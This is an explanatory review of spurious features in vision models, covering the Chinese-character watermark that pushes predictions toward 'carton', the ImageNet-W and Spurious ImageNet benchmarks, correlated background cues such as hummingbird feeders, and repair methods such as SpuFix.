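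A spurious feature is one that a classifier uses to predict a class even though the feature's presence does not imply that class. The carton watermark is a harmful spurious feature because it can make the classifier predict "carton" for an image that contains no carton.

*DORA* (2022) found such units in several networks. Its method makes feature visualisations of each unit, measures how all the other units in the layer respond to them, and flags units with an unusual pattern of responses. In ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, one flagged unit was number 154 of the 512 in the layer before the class scores. Its feature visualisations contained shapes like Chinese characters.

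To test the unit, the researchers pasted random Chinese characters onto ordinary photographs and compared its activation with and without them. They reported the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen clean one. Unit 154 scored 0.94. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the unit does not distinguish the two groups, and 1 that it separates them perfectly. The two sets of pictures differed only in the added text, so the result cannot come from watermarks that happened to be in the probe images. When the researchers fed the network the synthesised pictures for this and similar units, it mostly predicted "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom".

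### Earlier finds in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet

The first well-known case of this kind was in PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark built from Flickr photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag in a corner. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and participants overlooked these tags for many years.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps that divide a class score among a picture's pixels to examine an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, and a deep network that they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. For some horse pictures, the older classifier's heatmap was brightest on a tag in the picture. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed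 the prediction from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy did not reveal this reliance on the tag, because the test pictures had the same tags. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. A model therefore does not necessarily depend on a regularity in its training images. But the deep network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the pictures square.

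Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied a similar method to ImageNet and the network VGG-16. They grouped the heatmaps within each class, since a cluster far from the rest suggests that the network uses different evidence for those pictures. A person then inspected the clusters. The method only works if that person can recognise what the heatmaps highlight, so it misses camera and compression traces that the eye cannot see.

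The "carton" class had two marks, the Chinese characters in the centre and a small Alibaba watermark at the bottom right. "Garbage truck" had another, in the bottom left corner. To measure their effect, Anders and colleagues pasted each mark onto every validation image from 100 classes. They compared two networks, one given further training on images of all classes with the mark added and the other given the same training without it. For the Chinese characters, the first network was clearly more accurate on the marked images. For the other two marks, the networks' accuracy differed little, and neither mark lowered it much.

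The position of the marks may explain part of this. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that the usual preprocessing crops a picture to its centre, which removes most text in the bottom right corner. Anders and colleagues found the garbage-truck result surprising because the heatmaps had strongly highlighted that mark. A bright region in a heatmap is thus a reason to test a mark, but it does not measure how much the mark changes predictions.

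### Measuring the effect with ImageNet-W

None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set have the watermark, so ordinary validation accuracy does not show how much a model relies on it. That reliance may still lower accuracy on these photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network, gets 76% of all validation images right but only 48% of the cartons.

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W to measure the effect directly. They took all 50,000 validation images and wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle of each, in half-transparent white. On an image 224 pixels wide, the characters are 36 pixels in size. The labels stay the same, so the mark carries no information about the class. They then calculated two numbers for each model:

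- IN-W Gap = accuracy on ImageNet-W − accuracy on the original validation images
- Carton Gap = accuracy on cartons in ImageNet-W − accuracy on cartons in the original images

Adding the watermark to images would not change the accuracy of a model that didn't use it as a feature. It lowers ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 26.7 percentage points but raises its accuracy on cartons by 40 points, from 24 of the 50 carton images to 44.

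| Model | Trained on | Original accuracy (%) | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | ImageNet-1k | 78.5 | −14.8 | +22 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Web images with captions | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B, web images with captions | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |
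| SWAG ViT-H/14, new last layer only | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet-1k | 85.7 | −4.9 | +8 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, all layers fine-tuned | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet-1k | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 |

(CutMix is a training method that pastes parts of one picture into another. The ViT models are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. MAE first trains one to fill in missing patches.)

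Every model Li and colleagues tested had a Carton Gap above zero, and the average was 26.7 points. The two CLIP models in the table match pictures to written class names and were not trained on ImageNet's labels. The researchers found watermarked cartons in LAION too, which would explain why CLIP shows the effect.

Training on ImageNet appears to strengthen the association between the watermark and cartons in the three SWAG models that Li and colleagues tested. When they trained only a new last layer on ImageNet, the Carton Gaps were 18, 6 and 8 points. When they trained all the layers, the gaps were 24, 20 and 18 points. The IN-W Gap shrank for all three models, so a model can become more robust to the watermark overall while associating it more closely with cartons.

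The IN-W Gap reflects more than the carton association. Adding the mark raises the average probability that ResNet-50 gives to "carton" from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which seems too little to account for a drop in accuracy of 26.7 percentage points. For CLIP ViT-L/14, that probability rises by only 0.01 points, although accuracy falls by 4.4. The mark probably also lowers accuracy by covering the object or disturbing other features, and by raising the scores of other classes.

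Li and colleagues also tested other text, which provides a rough control. Writing "shortcut" in English lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 6.4 points and raised its carton accuracy by 8. Korean text lowered overall accuracy by 12.3 points and raised carton accuracy by 34, almost as much as the original mark. The Chinese characters for the numbers one to six, which have few strokes, reduced overall accuracy by only 6.1 points and raised carton accuracy by 22. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content, and they attribute the differences to the shapes of the characters. The feature appears to respond to rows of dense strokes, which some Korean text has and some Chinese text lacks, so "Chinese-character detector" may be a slightly inaccurate name for it.

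### Monitors, brooms, aprons and safes

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested all 1,000 classes for sensitivity to watermarks. They started with 998 ImageNet pictures and made four altered copies of each, adding seven random symbols at a random position. The symbols were Chinese characters in one copy, and Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits in the others. They ran the pictures through 20 networks trained on ImageNet and calculated an AUC for every class score and for every unit in the layer before the scores. Because a unit can also respond to a watermark by becoming less active, they defined its sensitivity as

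d = max(AUC, 1 − AUC),

so a unit that the watermark reliably switches off counts as much as one that it switches on.

Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Besides "carton", the classes whose scores they raised most consistently included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has any particular connection with writing. The classes most sensitive to the other scripts were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", where text is legitimate evidence.

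The most likely explanation is that sellers' photographs are common in these classes too. *DORA* supports this for two of them, "broom" and "safe". It found that both classes had high scores on some of the same ImageNet pictures, although the objects look nothing alike, and that those pictures had a watermark in common.

In InceptionV1, the scores of up to 285 classes were sensitive to the characters. A class can be sensitive even if its training photographs have no watermarks, because every class score is a weighted sum of the same units. A single strong watermark unit therefore shifts every score for which its weight is not close to zero. Training can give the unit a negative weight for classes whose photographs rarely have the watermark, which would also explain why Bykov and colleagues found classes whose scores reliably fall when the characters appear.

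A high AUC also gives little information about how often the mark changes the prediction. Nearly all of the 998 pictures show something other than a broom, so their broom scores are probably all low. If the mark raises each score slightly, the AUC can be high even if "broom" never becomes the top class. ImageNet-W measures changes in predictions, but the Carton Gap does so for only one class.

### Watermark units after fine-tuning

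Developers often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to another task, and the watermark units can remain afterwards. *DORA* tested DenseNet-121, in which one unit responded to Chinese characters and another to Latin letters. Both units still detected text after every weight in the network had been trained further on chest X-rays. The Latin unit's AUC was 0.84 before this training and 0.81 after. This does not show that the X-ray classifier used the unit for diagnosis.

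Another common approach is to train only a new last layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, and some of the new class scores became sensitive to Chinese characters. They then ranked the network's units by their sensitivity to these characters and retrained the last layer without the most sensitive ones. Leaving out 0.5% of the units greatly reduced the class scores' sensitivity, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

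The small drop in performance suggests that the remaining units supplied nearly all the information that Caltech-256 required. Performance might drop more on a task that requires finer distinctions or reading text. The method also requires knowing which artefact to look for, because the ranking depends on pasting that artefact onto pictures.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Networks often have several shortcuts for the same class, and suppressing one can increase reliance on the others. Li and colleagues compared this to the game Whac-A-Mole. They demonstrated it most clearly with UrbanCars, a dataset they made by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object beside each car. The task is to tell city types of car, such as sedans, from country types, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the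 time.

After ordinary training, a network lost 15.4 points of accuracy on pictures where only the background was mismatched, and 11.0 points where only the object was. Li and colleagues then used group DRO, which gives more weight to the kinds of picture a network does worst on. When they trained with labels for the object in each picture, the loss from a mismatched object fell to 0.5 points, but the loss from a mismatched background rose to 31.4. When they used background labels instead, the loss from a mismatched background fell to 4.2 points, but the loss from a mismatched object rose to 26.9.

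This probably happens because the method makes one cue less useful while the other still predicts the right answer 95% of the time. Unless the network gets better at recognising the cars themselves, relying more on the remaining cue is the easiest way to keep the training loss low.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, using altered pictures. They measured reliance on texture by how much accuracy fell when style transfer replaced the textures in a picture. For reliance on background, they measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the same class as the object.

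| Pictures used to retrain the last layer | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Random watermarks added | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Textures replaced | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Backgrounds swapped | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| All three, with separate last layers | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Replacing textures made the network less dependent on texture but increased the Carton Gap from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues point out that the watermark remains visible after style transfer and can stand out more. But the six-point increase corresponds to only three of the 50 carton images, so this is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

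The last row shows the paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble. It trains one last layer on the original pictures and another for each type of alteration. A further layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the last layers' outputs accordingly. The method reduced all the gaps in the table, but creating the altered pictures requires knowing the shortcuts in advance.

The second row also helps locate the problem within the network. Retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, so it cannot have removed the watermark units, yet the overall loss fell from 25.4 to 5.8 points, close to the 6.4 that ResNet-50 lost with English text. Most of the damage therefore came from the weights connecting those units to the class scores. The repaired network still contains the watermark detectors, but its predictions depend on them much less.

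### Newer models

The effect persists in newly trained models. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) trained small vision transformers from scratch on ImageNet-1k and averaged results over three runs. A standard ViT-S/16 had an IN-W Gap of −10.0 and a Carton Gap of 28.7 points. DeiT-S, which learns partly from another network's outputs, had gaps of −8.25 and 28.7. These Carton Gaps are within the range Li and colleagues reported for transformers trained on the same images.

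Van der Wal and colleagues also changed the attention mechanism, which controls how much each image patch draws on the others, to suppress irrelevant patches. The Carton Gap fell to 27.0 points for ViT-S/16 and 23.0 for DeiT-S. The drop for ViT-S/16 is smaller than the variation between runs and amounts to less than one carton image. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed image patches one at a time and found that watermarks were a common source of spurious evidence.

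The size of the effect is less clear in current general-purpose encoders, which train on much larger collections. There seem to be no published ImageNet-W scores for DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes ImageNet-W and uses three older encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, but it compares methods for removing a concept from an encoder's activations. Each method estimates the direction that represents the concept, and the benchmark subtracts the activations' component along it before a small classifier makes its prediction. The scores measure how well each method removes the concept and what else it damages, rather than how strongly the encoders associate the watermark with cartons.

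## Backgrounds and accompanying objects as learned features

Most of what surrounds an object in an ImageNet picture was part of the scene, unlike watermarks, which sellers add afterwards. Hummingbirds visit bird feeders, and people spray graffiti on freight cars. Networks trained on ImageNet also learn to use these surroundings to predict classes, which is less obviously a mistake than using watermarks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched all 1,000 classes for surroundings that make a network predict a class even when its object is missing.

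### When a correlation becomes harmful

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. An object such as a feeder is a correlated feature of a class such as hummingbird if it often appears with the bird but also appears without it. Like the carton watermark, it becomes spurious when a classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful when a feeder alone is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird". Correlation depends only on the images, while spuriousness and harm also depend on the model. If a feeder beside a blurred hummingbird slightly raises a classifier's confidence in the correct class, the feeder is a spurious feature but not a harmful one.

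One way these features can cause harm is spurious class extension, in which the classifier predicts a class for images that contain the associated feature but not the class object. It labels graffiti without a train "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves without an animal "koala". In the training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in pictures of hummingbirds. If the same is true of the test set, ordinary testing will not reveal the error, just as it did not reveal the classifier's reliance on source tags on horse images in PASCAL VOC.

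In the other case, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Fireboats and fountains both produce jets of water, but the jets are more common in ImageNet's fireboat pictures, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". These errors do lower test accuracy. One cue can also cause both problems. Parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in pictures of bees. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder, and four networks classify these photographs as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

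### Finding the feeder inside the class score

The search used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, trained to keep its predictions the same under small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. In a robust network, changing an image to raise a feature's response tends to produce recognisable objects that a person can judge, rather than the meaningless noise typical of an ordinary network.

The layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons. If neuron j has activation φⱼ(x) for picture x, and wⱼ is its weight for "hummingbird", then

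ψⱼ(x) = wⱼφⱼ(x)

is the amount that the neuron adds to the hummingbird score. The score f(x) is the sum of these amounts plus a constant.

Neuhaus and colleagues then took the training images of one class and applied principal component analysis to the values of ψ. This method finds the direction along which the values vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. All the images show hummingbirds, so the bird mainly affects the average. A feeder appears in only some of them and therefore produces variation. If vₗ is one of these directions, sₗ is the sum of its entries, and ψ̄ is the class average of ψ, the contribution of component l to the score is

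αₗ(x) = sₗ × [vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄)],

and the whole score is

f(x) = f̄ + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x),

where f̄ is the average score of the class's training images. The formula is exact, so it divides each prediction into parts without changing it.

For example, suppose that only two neurons affect the hummingbird score (the numbers are invented). One adds 5 whenever there is a bird. The other adds 4 when there is a feeder, as there is in 15% of the training images. The average contributions are 5 and 0.6, so f̄ is 5.6. Only the feeder neuron varies within the class, so the main component points along it. Its α is 3.4 for a picture with a feeder and −0.6 for one without. A feeder with no bird scores 5.6 + 3.4 − 5 = 4, not far below the 5 that a bird scores without a feeder.

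To see what the components stand for, Neuhaus and colleagues made feature visualisations of the 128 components with the most variation in each class, starting from a plain grey image. They kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. If such a picture shows a feeder and no bird, but the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feature is probably harmful.

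A researcher then looked at each synthesised picture, along with the five training images that had the highest αₗ and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps were brightest outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours, and produced 337 components. A second person reviewed them and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes. The true number is probably higher, since the second person reviewed only the marked components and nobody looked at more than ten per class.

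The feeder, one of the 322, is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. A cue can therefore become harmful even if more than two thirds of a class's images lack it.

The top training images all show a hummingbird as well as a feeder, so, as with the planetarium images, they are not enough to determine what the component responds to. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another collection, by αₗ. Among the highest-ranked photographs that the robust network assigned to the class, they looked for ones that lacked the class object but that three ordinary ImageNet networks also assigned to the class. They found 77 for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car".

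Many of the 77 images showed red flowers, partly because OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders. The researchers added feeder photographs from Flickr. The synthesised picture also had flower-like parts, so "bird feeder" may be too narrow a name for a component that responds to red, flower-like things in general.

The four networks agree, which indicates that the cue comes from the training images rather than a peculiarity of the robust network. Their agreement does not show how often feeders cause mistakes, because the researchers chose photographs on which the networks agreed. Researchers have since found the same cues with other methods. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies separate internal features for feeders and graffiti in a vision transformer, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds both cues from the connections between features.

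### Measuring and reducing the dependence

For a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the cues, each from a different class, and collected 75 photographs of each cue. Two people confirmed that every photograph showed the cue without the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class for it. A model's score for a class is an AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher class probability to a random validation image of the class than to a random photograph of the cue alone. A model that ignores the cue should score close to 1.

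They also proposed a repair, SpuFix, which removes the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score:

f_fix(x) = f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0),

where the sum runs over the components that people marked as spurious for the class. In the example above, the score of a feeder without a bird falls from 4 to 0.6. A bird with a feeder falls from 9 to 5.6, and a bird without one stays at 5.

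Other networks have different neurons, so SpuFix needs a matching direction in each. It computes αₗ in the robust network for all training images of the class, then takes the direction in the other network's weighted activations that covaries most with those values. This requires no new labels or retraining. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Accuracy with SpuFix (%) | AUC with SpuFix |
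|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4 | 0.630 | 56.8 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8 | 0.803 | 84.8 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1 | 0.850 | 81.1 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1 | 0.882 | 87.1 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0 | 0.910 | 87.0 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0 | 0.917 | 85.9 | 0.925 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, then 1k | 88.2 | 0.912 | 88.2 | 0.914 |
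| EVA-G/14 | Merged image collections, then 1k | 89.8 | 0.919 | 89.8 | 0.925 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the wider collection with about 21,000 classes, reduces the dependence on backgrounds and accompanying objects. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to the collection's labels, which include flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network that has to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds can no longer treat a feeder as a sign of a hummingbird. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k removes some of the benefit. ViT-B's score drops from 0.931 to 0.917, and ConvNeXt-L's from 0.943 to 0.910. However, two Swin transformers improved with fine-tuning, one of them from 0.808 to 0.877.

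Pretraining on hundreds of millions or billions of web images did not produce better scores than pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which suggests that labels for the cues matter as well as the number of images. Even with ImageNet-21k pretraining, some classes, including "flagpole" and "bakery", remain difficult after fine-tuning, and the AUC for a class can be as low as 0.5, no better than chance.

As with the watermark scores, a model can have a high AUC and still make many wrong predictions. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it classifies more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". Its AUC is high because it is less confident about these photographs than about those of real quills. However, the benchmark consists of photographs that had already misled at least two networks, so a model would probably fail less often on ordinary pictures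 of a feeder than the scores suggest.

SpuFix lowered the robust network's accuracy by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of this loss desirable, because the network had classified some images correctly for the wrong reason. In pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam", the usual cropping often removes the object, so the label can be inferred only from the surroundings. Most other networks lost no more than 0.1 points of accuracy, but for most the AUC also rose much less. CLIP's AUC rose from 0.912 to 0.914, so nearly all of the measured dependence remained.

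The researchers had used the same α values to choose the photographs and to build the fix, which could make the fix look more effective than it is. As a check, they collected ten photographs each for "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole" without using any model. The robust network predicted the class for 6, 8 and 7 of these photographs respectively before SpuFix, and for 3, 4 and 0 afterwards. The fix therefore also works on photographs found in other ways, though 30 photographs are too few to measure the effect precisely.

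### An earlier search, neuron by neuron

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had already searched for such features in a robust ResNet-50, but they looked at single neurons. They call a feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. The definition is based on what a feature shows, so a feature can be core or spurious even if it cannot trigger a prediction on its own.

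Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked a model's neurons for each class by their average contribution to the class score and kept the top five. For each neuron, five crowd workers looked at the images that activated it most, along with heatmaps and copies of the images altered to strengthen the feature. They judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A neuron counted as spurious if the majority answer was a separate object or the background. Across 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, including all five for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs of class and neuron in 357 classes.

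To test whether ordinary networks depend on these regions, Singla and Feizi added noise to them:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where z is random noise, σ sets its strength, and m is a mask with values near 1 where the neuron responds and near 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel's noise is multiplied by its mask value. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the "drake" images in their dataset. With mild noise on the areas they had marked as spurious, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points. With the same noise on parts of the bird, it fell by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, noise on core and spurious regions lowered the accuracy of four networks by similar amounts.

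Neuhaus and colleagues criticise both the search and the test. Ranking neurons by average contribution favours what all pictures of a class have in common. In the invented example above, the bird neuron contributes 5 on average and the feeder neuron only 0.6, so several bird neurons could easily fill the top five places. Singla and Feizi's actual search missed the feeder, although Neuhaus and colleagues found that the same robust network depends on it. Singla and Feizi found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

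The top neurons can also duplicate one another. For "badger", three of the five had the same five top-activating images. For "groom", four neurons responded to nearly the same images, but the crowd workers judged three spurious and one core. Principal components overlap less because they are orthogonal, but the network may not represent feeders and flowers along orthogonal directions, so a component can still mix several cues.

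Tests with noise cannot show whether a cue alone can trigger a prediction, which is the most serious criticism of them. The drake experiment instead tests whether the network needs the water when the duck is also in the picture, and photographs of feeders without birds cannot show that. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results about models without either being wrong. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, using noise, found transformers more sensitive to spurious regions than convolutional networks, while Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either when they used photographs of the cue alone.

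The larger study also found a neuron, probably for mountains, that the crowd workers judged spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". If it does detect mountains, the neuron itself is sound, and "spurious" describes only its connection to a particular class. Someone who lists a network's features without looking at those connections would have no reason to single it out.

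### Removing one patch at a time

Vision transformers allow a more direct test. They turn each patch of a picture into a token, which is a list of numbers, and can run on an incomplete set of tokens. Researchers can therefore delete a patch instead of covering it with black or grey, which might itself affect the network's output.

Kang and colleagues deleted each of the 196 tokens of a picture in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell. They call this fall the token's influence. They compared tokens inside the bounding box, the rectangle that annotators drew around the labelled object, with those outside it, using two indices:

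- average token spuriosity index (A-TSI) = average influence outside the box ÷ average influence inside it
- maximum token spuriosity index (M-TSI) = largest influence outside the box ÷ largest influence inside it

For example, suppose two tokens inside the box have influences of 0.02 and 0.01, and four outside have 0.06, 0, 0 and 0. Both averages are 0.015, so A-TSI is 1, while M-TSI is 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3. M-TSI therefore detects a small but decisive cue that the average can hide.

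Researchers compared three ViT-B/16 networks, trained in different ways, on the ImageNet validation images. They left out 11,221 images whose bounding boxes covered almost the whole picture. One network learned from labels throughout. The other two, DINO and MAE, first trained on unlabelled images. DINO learned to match the outputs of a second network, and MAE learned to fill in missing patches. All three classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one failed on each of another 12,458.

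| Training | A-TSI, all three correct | M-TSI, all three correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong | M-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

On the images that all three models got right, DINO depended least on what lay outside the bounding box. This suggests that models trained on the same images can use the background quite differently, depending on the training method. The difference nearly disappears on the harder images, and M-TSI varies so much between images that its standard deviation often exceeds its mean.

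Among the images that all three networks classified correctly, the classes with the highest average M-TSI for every network were "space bar" (2.56 to 4.99), "puck" (3.09 to 3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.18 to 4.83). Neuhaus and colleagues found that a network predicted "puck" for all of their ice hockey photographs without a visible puck, and they conclude that it never learned what a puck looks like.

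Kang and colleagues warn that the bounding box only approximates the relevant part of a picture. In one "rapeseed" picture the annotators drew it around a few plants, and in another around the whole field. The pictures for "space bar" look almost the same as those for "typewriter keyboard", and the keys outside the box belong to the same object as the bar. A high index for "space bar" therefore reflects how ImageNet divides things into classes more than it reflects a misleading background.

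For 12,419 images with exact outlines, using the outlines instead of boxes made little difference, usually changing the indices by less than 0.05. But outlines do not help if the annotators marked the wrong thing.

Object size creates another problem for M-TSI. If a ball covers two tokens, the largest influence outside the box is the highest of 194 values, while the largest inside is the higher of only two. Random variation alone would tend to push the index above 1. In the network trained with labels, the average M-TSI was 0.88 for correctly classified images whose boxes covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 for those whose boxes covered 121 to 160. This effect, rather than greater use of the background, may explain part of that difference.

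Deleting single tokens can also hide a dependence. If water fills half of a picture, deleting one patch leaves plenty of water, so each patch seems unimportant even if the network relies on the water as a whole. For "drake", adding noise to all of the water is probably the better test.

### Multimodal language models

The classifiers discussed so far mostly learned from ImageNet's labels. Multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, learn mainly from images paired with text. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether accompanying objects mislead these models too.

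For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 cues, which are things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked the pictures by how clearly each cue was present. Hosseini and colleagues then took the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked pictures for each cue and asked the model, in three wordings, whether the object was in the picture. They did this with pictures that contained the object and pictures that did not, and reported the cue with the largest effect. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" for the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet.

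| Model | Object present, cue present (%) | Object present, cue absent (%) | Object absent, cue present (%) | Object absent, cue absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent and more often reported objects that were not there when it was present. A feeder was the cue that most influenced LLaVA's answers about birds. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, did no better than the older Qwen2-VL. However, these are fairly small models, and the method overstates the effect because it always selects the cue with the largest one. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline to check that the effects were real, but they advise against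 using the results to rank models.

Differences other than the background could also explain the gap in recognition. For instance, pictures of a fire hydrant in a warehouse may differ from pictures of one in the street in lighting or in the size of the hydrant. The false positives are more convincing evidence that models use the background, because the object is absent from both sets of pictures.

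When Hosseini and colleagues told the models to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, false reports in the presence of a cue rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking the models to describe the picture first reduced these rates to 4.0% and 5.6%. But the models also missed more objects that were present, so part of the reduction came from answering "yes" less often overall.

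At least some of the effect arises before any language processing. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the part of such a model that turns a picture into numbers. These classifiers recognised objects about six percentage points less often without the cue, a gap similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same pictures. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly reports that CLIP often predicts "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks, whatever object they show. Trains and tracks appear together in photographs from almost any source, so such correlations are not specific to ImageNet.

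### Whether context is spurious at all

People also use surroundings to recognise objects. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, describes how context makes recognition faster and more accurate, especially when the object is partly hidden. *Position* (2024) argues that explanations of vision models should include context, since a blackboard is good evidence that a room with a chair in it is a classroom. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, add that removing the background can make some tasks nearly impossible, such as telling whose dog is in a picture when the only clue is its owners. But they also show a cheetah in the snow in South Africa, where the background wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

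Context helps some models recognise objects but hinders others. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that hiding everything but the object raised LLaVA's recognition accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. Making all models ignore backgrounds would therefore make some of them less accurate.

The definition of a harmful feature avoids much of this objection, because it allows a feeder to raise the probability of a hummingbird as long as the feeder does not determine the answer alone. How much it should raise the probability depends on how often the two occur together. In the training set, every hummingbird feeder comes with the label "hummingbird", so a network that treats the feeder as conclusive is never wrong there. Suppose only one feeder photograph in ten shows a hummingbird elsewhere. The feeder then justifies a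 probability of 10%, and a clear view of an empty feeder should bring that close to zero. Training on ImageNet does little to produce this behaviour, because the dataset has no pictures of empty feeders under another label.

A stronger objection is that an ImageNet classifier must assign every image to one of 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these". For a photograph of an empty feeder, "hummingbird" may be the least bad label. This probably accounts for some of the results on Spurious ImageNet, and it would also help explain why networks with a class for feeders do better. It cannot explain the bees on the feeder or the fountains labelled "fireboat", where the right class was available. It also does not apply to the multimodal models, which could have output "no".

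Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 papers and found four overlapping criteria. Papers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold for new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was something a person would not use (18%). The feeder is spurious by the first criterion wherever feeders hang empty, but not by the last, since people would use it too. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi met the same difficulty with "matchstick". The flame is spurious by their definition, but when it is bright enough to hide the match, it is the best evidence that a match is there.

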